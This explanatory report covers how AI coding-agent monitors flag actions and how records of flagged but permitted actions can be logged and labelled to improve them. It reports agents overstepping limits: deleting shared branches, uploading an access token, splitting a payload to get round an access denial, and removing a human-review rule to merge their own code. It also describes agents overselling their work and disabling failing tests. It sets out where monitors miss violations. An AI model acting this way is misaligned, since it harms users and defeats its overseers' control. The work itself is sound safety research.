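# Using records of flagged but permitted agent actions to improve monitors

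## Which actions are flagged but permitted, and what their records show

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands on a computer, edit files, call other programs and send data over a network, often taking hundreds of steps towards a goal that a person has set. Most of those steps are harmless, but a few do things that nobody asked for. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of such incidents, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a codebase) from a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In each case the agent was working on the user's task but took more initiative than the user intended.

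Organisations that run agents often use a monitor, which is a separate model or a set of rules that scores the agents' actions for danger. The score may be a number between 0 and 1, or just a yes or no. The operator picks a threshold, and the monitor flags actions that score above it. A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions but also flags more harmless ones.

A flag is only a suspicion, and someone has to judge the action to find out whether the suspicion was right. An action is a violation if a careful reviewer with the full context would have stopped it, even if no harm followed. For example, an agent that cancels a colleague's computing job on a guess has committed a violation, whether or not the colleague needed the job. A false alarm is a flagged action that is not a violation, and a miss is a violation that the monitor did not flag. A label is a recorded judgement of whether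 an action was a violation.

An action is permitted if it ran, whether or not a monitor flagged it, and blocked if something stopped it before it ran. Many flagged actions run, and each leaves a record of the flag, what the agent did, and what happened as a result. Reviewers can label these records, and engineers can use the labels to adjust the monitor's scores or train the next monitor.

### The four cases

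Every action is flagged or not, and permitted or blocked. A reviewer can learn quite different things from each of the four combinations.

Flagged but permitted actions are the most informative per action. The reviewer can read the command, look at its effects and check whether the user complained or repaired something afterwards. There are also fairly few of these actions, and if the monitor is any good, violations are more common among them than among actions in general.

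When a monitor blocks a flagged action, the reviewer can see the command but not its consequences. Anthropic's post gives an example, adapted from the incident log, of the kind of command its monitor is designed to block. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete. If a monitor blocks such a command, a reviewer can still say that the request was too vague to authorise it. It is harder to establish whether anybody needed the branches, because they were never deleted and nobody had a chance to miss them.

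Most actions are unflagged and permitted, and these include every miss that did damage. These actions take effect, but normally nobody checks the consequences. Some were never scored, because many systems exempt whole classes of routine action from monitoring to save time and money.

The remaining actions are those that the monitor passed but something else stopped, such as a missing access right or a user who hit the stop key. There are usually few of these, but they deserve attention because a person who stops an action that the monitor passed may have found something the monitor missed. Anthropic built one of its test sets partly from sessions in which an employee had refused an action.

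### How a flagged action goes ahead

In the oldest arrangement, a person decides whether each flagged action goes ahead. Claude Code's manual mode, for example, uses simple rules to pick out the commands that need permission, and the user approves or refuses each one. The rules are a crude monitor, and each prompt is in effect a flag. Users accepted 93% of these prompts by Anthropic's count in March 2026, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), so nearly everything this monitor flags goes ahead. Each approval looks like a label, but it is weak evidence that the action was safe because many users click by habit.

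Anthropic responded to this fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier model decides, in the user's place, which actions to allow and which to block. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run without the classifier's review, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and undo through version control. The classifier reviews shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and file operations elsewhere on the machine, unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them.

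The classifier works in two stages. Stage 1 outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it outputs "no", the action runs. If it outputs "yes", the same input goes to stage 2, which reasons step by step before it decides. Only stage 2 can block an action. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them.

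Anthropic tested the two stages in March 2026 on ordinary actions by its own staff, on real dangerous actions from its incident records, and on synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. The last column below is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Test set | Stage 1 alone | Both stages | Flagged, then let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% flagged | 0.4% blocked | 8.1 points |
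| 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% missed | 17% missed | 10.4 points |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed | 3.9 points |

The subtraction works because stage 2 sees only what stage 1 has flagged, so every additional miss in the full pipeline is a dangerous action that stage 1 flagged and stage 2 cleared. Stage 2 cleared about 10% of the real dangerous actions, or roughly one in nine of those stage 1 had caught, although with a test set of 52 that is only about five actions. It also greatly reduced interruptions for Anthropic. Per 10,000 ordinary actions, stage 1 flagged about 850, and the full pipeline blocked 40.

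In most of the cleared violations that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review), and the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the history of the shared code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Labelled examples of cleared flags therefore look valuable, since most would illustrate the distinction that the instructions failed to convey.

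Violations may be rare among the cleared flags, however. Their share depends on how common dangerous actions are, which the tests above do not measure. Suppose, for illustration, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, stage 1 would flag about 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 849 of the other 9,990. Stage 2 would then clear 1 of the 9 and about 809 of the 849. A reviewer would have to read about 800 cleared flags to find one violation.

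More recent figures cover auto mode as a whole and do not separate its two stages. In the study that Anthropic reported in August 2026, auto mode blocked 89% of 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. On synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic. Auto mode did much worse on AmPermBench, a test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage the action could do. According to BestHub's summary, *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it let through 115 of 142 violations, or 81%. These results are compatible because requests with unclear scope test the weakness that Anthropic had described much more than plainly dangerous commands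 do.

The number of flagged but permitted actions has grown. By November 2026, auto mode had become the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar arrangement with a different first step. It normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit one designated folder and run local commands without network access. It must request permission for any action that needs more access. The sandbox boundary thus serves as a rule-based monitor, and each request to cross it is a flag. Users previously answered these requests themselves. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that answers them instead, based on the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact.

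An illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI covers 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Auto-review therefore approved about a hundred flagged actions for every one it denied, though this ratio depends on how an organisation has set up its sandbox.

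Almost all of the 713 approved requests were presumably fine, since requests are often mundane network calls or short scripts. But Auto-review denied only 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, so it would have approved nearly one in ten. Auto-review never sees the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model with hidden aims could act there unobserved, or could write a request that looks innocent.

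A flagged action can also go ahead because the monitor reads the transcript too late to stop it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI oversaw its internal coding agents this way. The monitor, built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, examined each conversation, including the agent's internal reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and assigned a category and a severity. People then investigated the suspicious cases. In five months the system covered tens of millions of trajectories (complete records of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from staff deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level.

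This design has an advantage over a gate for collecting labels because the monitor blocks nothing, so reviewers can examine the consequences of the flagged actions that ran. In one case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a payload into small steps so that no single step looked wrong. The investigation led OpenAI to rewrite a prompt that had encouraged the behaviour, and similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

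OpenAI could not tell from the alerts how many incidents the monitor had missed. The monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported independently, which is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on open-ended real traffic.

OpenAI has since moved closer to intervention. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious activity to more expensive automated investigators. The system pages the safety, security and research teams about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot rule out a breach within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By October the system had four automated layers ahead of the human response, according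 to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). But the action that set off the alarm has usually already run, so the pause affects only what would have come next. Whenever a layer dismisses a flag from the layer below, that also adds another flagged but permitted action.

Anthropic has already used such records to compare manual approval with auto mode. For its August article, it took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such use. A model then graded the severity of any harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages do not give the rate of serious harm across all sessions, and the comparison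 would be skewed if the pipeline detects problems better in one mode than in the other.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 200 are violations. The monitor flags 2,000 actions. A second check blocks 200 of the flagged actions and clears the other 1,800. For simplicity, only the second check can block an action, so one of the four cases is empty.

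| | Violations | Not violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and blocked | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Flagged and permitted | 60 | 1,740 | 1,800 |
| Not flagged, permitted | 80 | 97,920 | 98,000 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

Two ratios describe the monitor. Precision is the share of flagged actions that are violations, and recall is the share of all violations that the monitor flags:

precision = (60 + 60) / 2,000 = 6%

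recall = (60 + 60) / 200 = 60%

The second check sorted the flagged actions usefully, since 30% of those it blocked were violations, compared with 3.3% of those it cleared. But it cleared nine times as many actions as it blocked, so both groups contain the same number of violations. Reviewing only the cleared actions would put the monitor's precision at 3.3%, when the true figure is 6%.

"Miss" can refer to a violation that the monitor failed to catch or, for a system that blocks, to any violation that the whole system let through. Here the monitor missed 80 violations, but the whole system let 140 through, because the second check released 60 that the monitor had caught. Auto mode's 17% is a miss rate for the whole system, while the 6.6% is for stage 1 alone.

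Now suppose that reviewers label all 2,000 flagged actions and make no mistakes. They find 120 violations and can state the precision exactly. For the recall they need the total number of violations, which is 120 plus however many the monitor missed, and nobody has looked at the 98,000 actions where those would be. Call the unknown number M:

recall = 120 / (120 + M)

Recall is 100% if M is 0 and 60% if M is 80, as in the table. If 1% of the unflagged actions are violations, M is 980 and recall is about 11%. The 2,000 reviews would look the same in all three cases, so reviewers cannot distinguish an excellent monitor from a poor one by reviewing more flagged actions.

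Statisticians call data of this kind selective labels, because labels exist only for cases that an earlier decision picked out, which here are the actions the monitor flagged. Estimating M requires reviewing some unflagged actions too. With 80 violations among the 98,000 unflagged actions, a reviewer sampling them at random would read about 1,225 for each violation found, compared with 30 among the flagged actions that were cleared.

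Banks have used the same structure for much longer. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on one in commercial use. The payment terminal checks details such as the PIN and the balance, and then a few hand-written rules block plainly fraudulent payments. The bank authorises the rest and scores them for suspicion afterwards. Investigators have time to check only a few of the highest-ranked alerts each day. They phone the cardholders, label each payment as genuine or fraudulent, and use the labels to update the scoring model. The refused payments correspond to the 200 blocked actions in the example, the alerts to the 1,800 cleared flags, and the remaining payments to the 98,000. The remaining payments have no label until a cardholder disputes one or enough time passes without a dispute for the bank to count them as genuine. The parallel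 with coding agents is weakest here. Cardholders receive statements and have a financial reason to read them, so they eventually discover many of the frauds the bank missed. Users of a coding agent receive no comparable statement, so a violation that nobody flagged can stay unknown for as long as nothing visibly breaks.

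## What to record when an action is flagged and permitted

Coding agents already produce logs. Claude Code, for instance, can export an event for each permission decision and for each completed command. These logs help administrators track usage, cost and security, but they leave out several things an engineer needs to recalibrate or retrain a monitor.

The fuller record below is invented. It comes from the organisation in the earlier example, whose agent took 100,000 actions. A user wrote, "The disk on build-02 is full, please make some room." The agent deleted nine folders of old builds from a server that several teams share. The monitor flagged the deletion and the second check cleared it.

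| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record and group | Record 88214; task T-2291; action 31 of 46 |
| Proposed action | `rm -rf /srv/cache/nightly-2026-0*` |
| Action as run | Identical |
| Target | Server build-02, shared; nine folders (names attached), 212 GB; owner: release team |
| Context the monitor saw | Exact copy attached: the user's messages and the agent's 30 earlier commands |
| Context the monitor did not see | Stored separately: the agent's prose and the output of the 30 commands |
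| Raw score and threshold | 0.81; threshold 0.50 |
| Monitor | Model M-7, prompt 14, copy of all rules in force |
| Permitted by | Second check, model C-3, prompt 5 |
| Reason given | "User asked for space; cached builds can be regenerated" |
| Can it be undone? | Yes, from a backup that expires on 16 November |
| Selection probability | 0.10 for review (random draw); 1.00 for release |
| Timestamps (2 November 2026) | Proposed 14:02:11; scored 14:02:12; cleared 14:02:15; finished 14:02:41 |
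| Consent and deletion date | Account allows training use; delete on 2 May 2027 |
| Later evidence | 3 November, 09:20: release team reports missing builds. 11:05: administrator restores them from backup |
| Label | None yet |

The command alone does not identify what the agent deleted. The asterisk matches any ending, and nobody can list the matching folders once they are gone, so the record has to name them. The proposed command and the command that ran get separate fields because they can differ. In Claude Code, a permission decision may rewrite a tool's input before the tool runs, according to Anthropic's monitoring guide. The standard export also truncates argument values longer than 512 characters, so it can omit a dangerous line at the end of a long script.

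An operator must also decide what counts as one action. Anthropic's auto mode classifier treats a chain of commands joined by "&&" as a single action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, so a record of that action must also include them.

Unlike a yes or no, the raw score lets an engineer work out how many flags a threshold of 0.7 would have produced, or check whether about 80% of the actions scored near 0.8 are violations. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, logs its classifier's verdict as "allow", "block", "no_verdict" or "unavailable", according to Anthropic's guide to the product. If the classifier works in two stages, as it does in Claude Code, "allow" covers both the actions that stage 1 passed and those that stage 2 cleared, so an analyst could not use this field to find the flagged but permitted actions. Cowork also denies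 a call when the classifier reaches no verdict, so a denial does not always mean that the classifier judged the action dangerous.

A score is hard to interpret without knowing exactly which monitor produced it, and a version number may not identify the monitor. Claude Code's auto mode combines built-in rules, which change between releases, with rules from the organisation and the individual developer. It also reads the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent. According to Anthropic's configuration reference, a developer's exceptions can override some of the organisation's block rules. Two colleagues on the same release may therefore have different monitors. Claude Code has a command that prints the rules in force, and an operator can save its output whenever the rules change.

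The record should also identify who or what permitted the action. Codex logs whether a decision came from the configuration or from the user, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026). Claude Code distinguishes six sources, but one, "config", covers project settings, personal rules, company policy, inherently safe tools and permissions granted earlier in the session. The event does not show which of these applied. When a user in an interactive session clicks "don't ask again", Claude Code logs one user approval and then labels every later match "config". One careless click can therefore permit hundreds of actions with the same label as actions permitted by company policy.

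The meaning of a logged value can change too. Before version 2.1.216, Anthropic recorded a failed permission request as a refusal by the user, but it now records it as "config". An analyst who did not know the software version might mistake this change for a fall in user refusals.

Whether an action can be undone depends on the command and on whether a backup exists. Anthropic graded flagged sessions for severity, giving 0 to a fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 to company-wide, irreversible harm. The same deletion could fall at either end of this scale depending on the backup, and backups expire. A reviewer who reads the sample record before 16 November can still have the folders restored.

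Separate timestamps show whether the flag came before or after the action ran, and how long each piece of later evidence took to arrive.

### What nobody can rebuild later

Some information missing from a record can be filled in later. An engineer can look up who owns a server, or rerun an old monitor on the saved context to get an approximate score if the model is still available. But the engineer usually can't recover the selection probability or the context at decision time if the record omits them.

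Suppose the organisation reviews all 100 cleared flags with a score above 0.9 and a random tenth of the other 1,700. Of the 60 violations among the cleared flags, 20 score above 0.9 and 40 do not. Reviewers would find about 24 violations in 270 records, or 8.9%, although the true rate among the 1,800 cleared flags is 3.3%. To estimate the true rate from the reviewed records, an analyst needs to know each record's probability of selection and weight the record by the inverse of that probability.

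Teams can rarely work out afterwards how likely an action was to be selected for review, because they change their review rules from week to week and reviewers add cases that happen to interest them. These added cases have no known selection probability, so the record should mark them as hand-picked. An action that the rule could never have selected gets a probability of 0, so that analysts can see which part of the traffic the labels cannot cover.

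The context disappears because the agent and its users keep working. For example, before a command that could discard uncommitted work, auto mode's classifier now receives the repository's git status, which lists changes not yet saved to the project's history. That list is different once the command has run, so an engineer who later tries a new monitor on the case can't give it the input it would have had at the time.

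Without the context, a reviewer also cannot tell whether the monitor misjudged the evidence or never had it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that acts on "job abc123" when the user never named that job. Without the command output, the classifier cannot distinguish a name the agent found in a query result from one it made up, and better training would not fix that error. The reviewer does need the output, so the sample record includes it but stores it apart from the monitor's input. A monitor trained on both would learn to rely on information that it never receives in use.

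When one agent delegates work to another, the classifier that checks the second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of a user message, so the task looks fully authorised. The record needs both that instruction, because the classifier received it, and the user's original request.

### Linking records to later evidence

Evidence about a permitted action often arrives through a different system, such as version control, a backup tool or a help desk. A shared identifier makes it easy to match that evidence to the action. Claude Code gives every tool call its own ID, which appears on both the permission decision and the result. With detailed logging on, it also records the identifier of each commit (a saved set of code changes) that the agent makes. If somebody later reverses that commit with `git revert`, the new commit's message includes the old commit's identifier by default,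 so a simple search can link the two.

Deletions and uploads leave no such identifier. To connect the restored folders to record 88214, the organisation would have to search its backup logs for the same server and paths. Tracing, which follows one request through several programs, can help. When it is on, Claude Code passes a trace identifier to the shell commands it starts, and the programs those commands run can write that identifier into their own logs.

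Complaints and incident reports are harder to match to a flagged action, since people tend to describe the damage and may not know that an agent caused it. Each link should therefore be labeled as based on an exact identifier or on a guess from the time and place. New evidence should go in dated entries that leave the original fields unchanged, so that an analyst can see what was known on a given day. Deciding what the evidence proves is a separate step, since people also revert changes that were proper.

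Links to saved transcripts need maintenance. Anthropic warns that the format of Claude Code's transcripts changes between versions and that any release may break a pipeline that depends on it.

### Grouping related actions

An agent that misreads a request may act on the mistake fifty times. The fifty records then contain little more information than one of them would. Survey statisticians use a standard formula for this. If n records come from groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two records in the same group, the effective number of independent records is

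n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 1,000 flagged actions come from 20 tasks, with 50 actions in each, they are equivalent to 1,000 independent records when ρ, the correlation between actions in the same task, is 0, about 39 when it is 0.5, and 20 when it is 1. An analyst who ignored the grouping would be far too confident in any violation rate computed from them. Engineers also need the grouping when they split the data for training and testing, since near-copies of one action could otherwise end up in both sets.

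The identifiers in existing logs do not quite correspond to tasks. In Claude Code, the prompt identifier changes with every user message and the session identifier changes when the user clears the conversation, so one task can span several of each. An operator does better to assign its own identifier to each task, perhaps the number of the ticket the agent is working on, and to attach it to any subagents.

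Blocked attempts belong in the same group as the permitted action that follows them. After auto mode blocks an action, the agent tries another way, and Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If an agent is blocked twice while trying to send a file to an outside server, then succeeds with a differently worded command, that command might look routine by itself. A reviewer who saw the two earlier attempts would interpret it very differently.

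### Keeping a sample of unflagged actions

A random audit, in which people review randomly chosen actions whether or not the monitor flagged them, requires the same fields for unflagged actions as for flagged ones. If the records of unflagged actions contain only a tool name and a time, reviewers cannot judge them. A new monitor trained on both kinds of record might also learn to distinguish full records from sparse ones, which would be useless in practice.

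Since the context cannot be rebuilt, the system has to randomly choose whether to sample an action when it happens and save the full record then. In the running example, a 1% sample of the 98,000 unflagged actions would add 980 records, about half as many as the flagged actions already produce.

Some of these actions will have no score, because systems such as auto mode exempt routine actions from review. The record should mark them as "not scored", since a score of 0 would imply that the monitor had rated them safe. Engineers can run the monitor on the saved context later if they want a score. Claude Code has a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of the user's rules, which adds some delay.

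### Secrets, personal data and consent

A full transcript may contain passwords, access tokens, customer records and private remarks. Claude Code and Codex redact the text of user prompts from exported logs by default. This is sensible for a usage dashboard, but it removes the evidence reviewers need most, because they can't judge whether the user consented to an action without seeing the user's words.

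Redaction can preserve more of the evidence if it replaces each secret with a consistent label. For example, "Token A, owner: deploy service" hides the token but still lets a reviewer see that the agent read it in step 12 and sent it to an outside address in step 31. Engineers can substitute a fake token in the same format so the monitor still trains on realistic input. If redaction still removes too much, an operator can keep the original in an encrypted store that few people can open and delete it sooner than the rest of the record.

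A log that leaves out all content can still identify users. According to Anthropic's guide to Cowork, Cowork's metadata-only export still includes the paths of folders that users connect and, for customers who use Anthropic's own service, email addresses.

A user who allows a record to be read for security purposes has not necessarily agreed to its use in training a model, so the record should state what the user agreed to and when. Consent can also bias the data. If companies with valuable code are more likely to refuse, data from consenting accounts, such as Anthropic's flagged sessions, will underrepresent the companies where a violation would do the most harm.

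### Retention under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its release, and oversee its operation. The Article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems. For other high-risk systems, the data to record depends on the system's purpose and a risk assessment, as the appliedAI Institute explains.

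Providers, which develop the systems, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text of Article 19 published by activeMind.legal. Deployers, which use the systems, must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Other laws, especially on data protection, may set a different period.

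These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The National Law Review notes that the Annex III date had been 2 August 2026. A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

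Most coding agents will probably fall outside these rules. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Whether a system falls under one of the listed uses depends on its intended purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines. An agent that writes software for a shop would normally not be covered, while one that ranks job applicants could be. According to Gowling WLG, another law firm, the draft guidelines assess connected agents as a whole, so a company cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents. The 2026 amendment mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, so it does not make every agent high-risk.

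Meeting the retention duty would not make a log suitable for improving a monitor, because Article 12 does not explicitly require a selection probability or a raw score. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that in high-risk work, logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls do not meet even Article 12's requirements, because many failures arise from how people delegate to the system and oversee it.

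Some evidence may also take more than six months to arrive, but data protection law may prevent an organisation from keeping whole transcripts that long. One compromise is to delete the transcript on its due date and keep the score, monitor version, selection probability, group and label, provided these no longer identify anyone. Engineers could still use these records to recalibrate the old monitor's scores, but they could not train a new monitor on the deleted context or ask a second reviewer to check the label.

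## Deciding whether a permitted action should have been stopped

Record 88214, which covers the deletion of the release team's old builds from a shared server, still has no label. One reviewer might call the action harmless because an administrator restored everything from backup the next morning. Another might call it a violation because the agent deleted another team's files based on the instruction "please make some room". Both have a point, because the first is describing the outcome and the second is judging whether the action should have been allowed.

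A monitor that blocks actions must do so before their outcomes are known, so its training labels should record whether each action should have been stopped given what could be known at the time. The "full context" in the definition of a violation therefore includes every fact that somebody could have checked beforehand, such as who owned the folders, and excludes whatever happened afterwards. By that standard, the deletion was a violation because neither the user nor the agent had authority over the release team's files, although the backup made it less serious.

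Now suppose a user asks an agent to upgrade the payment library to a specific version on a service the user owns. The agent runs the tests, which pass, and deploys the upgrade as instructed. The new version has a bug that nobody had reported, and customer payments fail for forty minutes. This does far more damage than a morning without old builds, but a careful reviewer would have let the upgrade run.

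| | Deletion of old builds | Library upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Should a reviewer have stopped it? | Yes | No |
| Did lasting harm follow? | No | Yes |
| Lesson from the judgement | Check who owns shared files before deleting them | Allow changes that the owner has specified |
| Lesson from the outcome | Deleting shared files is safe | Requested upgrades are dangerous |

An engineer who trained the monitor on outcomes would mislabel both cases. The monitor would probably give the same deletion a lower score the next time, when the server might have no backup. It would also start flagging upgrades that users had explicitly requested, and most of those flags would be false alarms, because neither the request nor the command distinguished the bad upgrade from a good one.

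Each record should still have a separate field for outcomes. Outcomes show how serious a violation was, and they can draw attention to an action that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. They can also change the standard for later actions. After a fifth outage from the same library, for example, a careful reviewer would know to insist on a gradual rollout, so the next sudden upgrade could fairly count as a violation. The earlier upgrades should keep their labels, since nobody knew of the risk at the time.

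Child welfare agencies have the same problem. Hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate, and some agencies give them a model that predicts whether the child will later be removed from the home. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) found that the workers recognised some high-risk cases that the recorded outcome did not fully capture. A child can be in danger without needing to leave home, and the social worker's visit may itself reduce the danger. Similarly, a colleague who quietly restores a file removes the evidence that an agent should not have deleted it.

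De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts' decisions where the experts are consistent and from outcomes elsewhere. Usually only one expert has assessed each case, so the researchers infer consistency by training a model to predict the experts' decisions. They select the cases where the model is nearly certain, except those where its certainty depends heavily on one or a few experts. The method improved precision on the cases that the outcome labels had missed. It assumes that consistent experts are right, but a whole team can make the same mistake.

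### When the command is not enough

A reviewer may need to see what a command did before judging whether it should have run. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a common way to rebuild a project. In one workspace it deletes only files that the build can regenerate, but in another the project's build file defines "clean" to delete the source code and its history. A reviewer who reads only the command has to give both cases the same label.

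Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks of this kind, each with a safe twin that had the same request and command but harmless code behind it. Approvers that relied on text blocked both the dangerous commands and their safe twins. Their own system first runs the command in a sandbox, shows the approver a short report of the effects, and undoes them if the approver objects. With this system, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. The new system blocked 1.0% of the safe twins.

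Reviewers can see what a permitted command such as `make clean` did, because it has already run. But if the monitor's input doesn't include the build file that defines the command, training on the reviewers' violation labels would teach the monitor to treat `make clean` as suspicious everywhere. Such a record should keep its violation label and get a second label showing that the monitor's input was not enough to decide the case. Engineers can then count the record as a miss when they measure the monitor and leave it out when they train.

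### Four sources of labels

| Source | Cost per label | Speed | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's approval | Almost nothing | Seconds | Users approve most dangerous commands |
| A trained reviewer | Highest | Minutes of reading, often after days in a queue | Reviewers overlook some violations and differ on unclear cases |
| Later outcomes | Low, apart from tracing the cause | Hours to months | Harmless violations look safe; proper actions that went wrong look bad |
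| A stronger model that regrades the transcript | Low | Minutes | Models lose track of problems that span many steps, and repeat their mistakes across the whole dataset |

The user's approval is the most tempting evidence to use, since Claude Code and Codex already log it. In its August 2026 study, Anthropic tested how reliable that evidence is. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being tested. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

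The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
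| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would therefore have caught only 6 more commands. The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers weren't risking their own code, and a developer with a production database open may read more carefully. But every planted command was clearly dangerous, and people may find subtler ones harder to spot. Even if real users caught three times as large a share of such commands, they would still approve more than half.

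A short calculation shows how little an approval changes. Suppose that 1% of the actions put to users are violations. Users approve 97% of all prompts and, if they resemble the testers, 86.4% of the violations. The share of violations among approved actions is then

0.01 × 0.864 / 0.97 = 0.89%

So the approval has lowered the chance of a violation from 1% to 0.89%, or only to 0.98% at the late-session catch rate of 5%. A refusal is more informative because it raises the chance to 4.5% (0.01 × 0.136 / 0.03), although most refused actions would still be harmless.

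An engineer should therefore treat an approved action as unlabelled. Marking approved actions "safe" would put 86% of the violations that reached users into the training data as examples of good behaviour. The same error can distort a test. Trębacz and colleagues measured the usability of Auto-review, OpenAI's automated approver, partly by how often it accepted requests that users had approved. This is a reasonable measure of how much it interrupts people, but an approver would score lower for correctly denying a violation that the user had approved. Trębacz and colleagues note that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences.

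Approval is evidence of consent, which only the user can give, and it is stronger evidence when the user understands the choice. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, so an approved plan is probably better evidence of what the user wanted than an approved request. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that oversight requires knowing the system, seeing its actions, having control over it and having time to intervene. A user who is shown a truncated command in the middle of other work has very little of this.

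### Regrading transcripts with a stronger model

A model can read thousands of transcripts in the time a person takes to read a few, but somebody has to check its grades. A 2026 study of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions is a useful example of how to do this. The researchers took the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from their own internal traffic, and looked for two behaviours. One was overselling, in which the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. The other was monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens or bypasses a check on its own work, for instance by switching off a failing test.

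The researchers started with an informal description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts. A Claude model expanded these into a rubric with a definition, a step-by-step procedure, worked examples and an output format, and the researchers edited it by hand. They ran each rubric on 100 random sessions, read cases the judge had marked as severe, compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set, and revised the wording.

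Claude Opus 5 served as the judge. After several rounds of revising the rubrics, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, challenge every severe verdict. It wrote the best case it could that the behaviour was absent, then decided whether the verdict should stand. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

The judge had to write out its reasoning, then answer separately whether the behaviour was present, whether the case was close, and whether it was severe. The rubric for monitor evasion specified what counted as consent. If a user said to skip the review step this once, the agent had permission to skip it. "Just get it done" gave no such permission, and a plain "yes" counted only if the user knew what the agent was about to bypass. This distinction matters for the cleared violations described earlier, in which auto mode's classifier detected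 the danger but misjudged the user's consent.

A violation also still counted if the agent later repaired it. In one session, an agent removed the rule requiring a human review, merged its own code into the main branch, and put the rule back. The merge triggered a deployment, which completed normally. The session would have been labeled a success if judged by its outcome, but it is severe under the judge's rubric.

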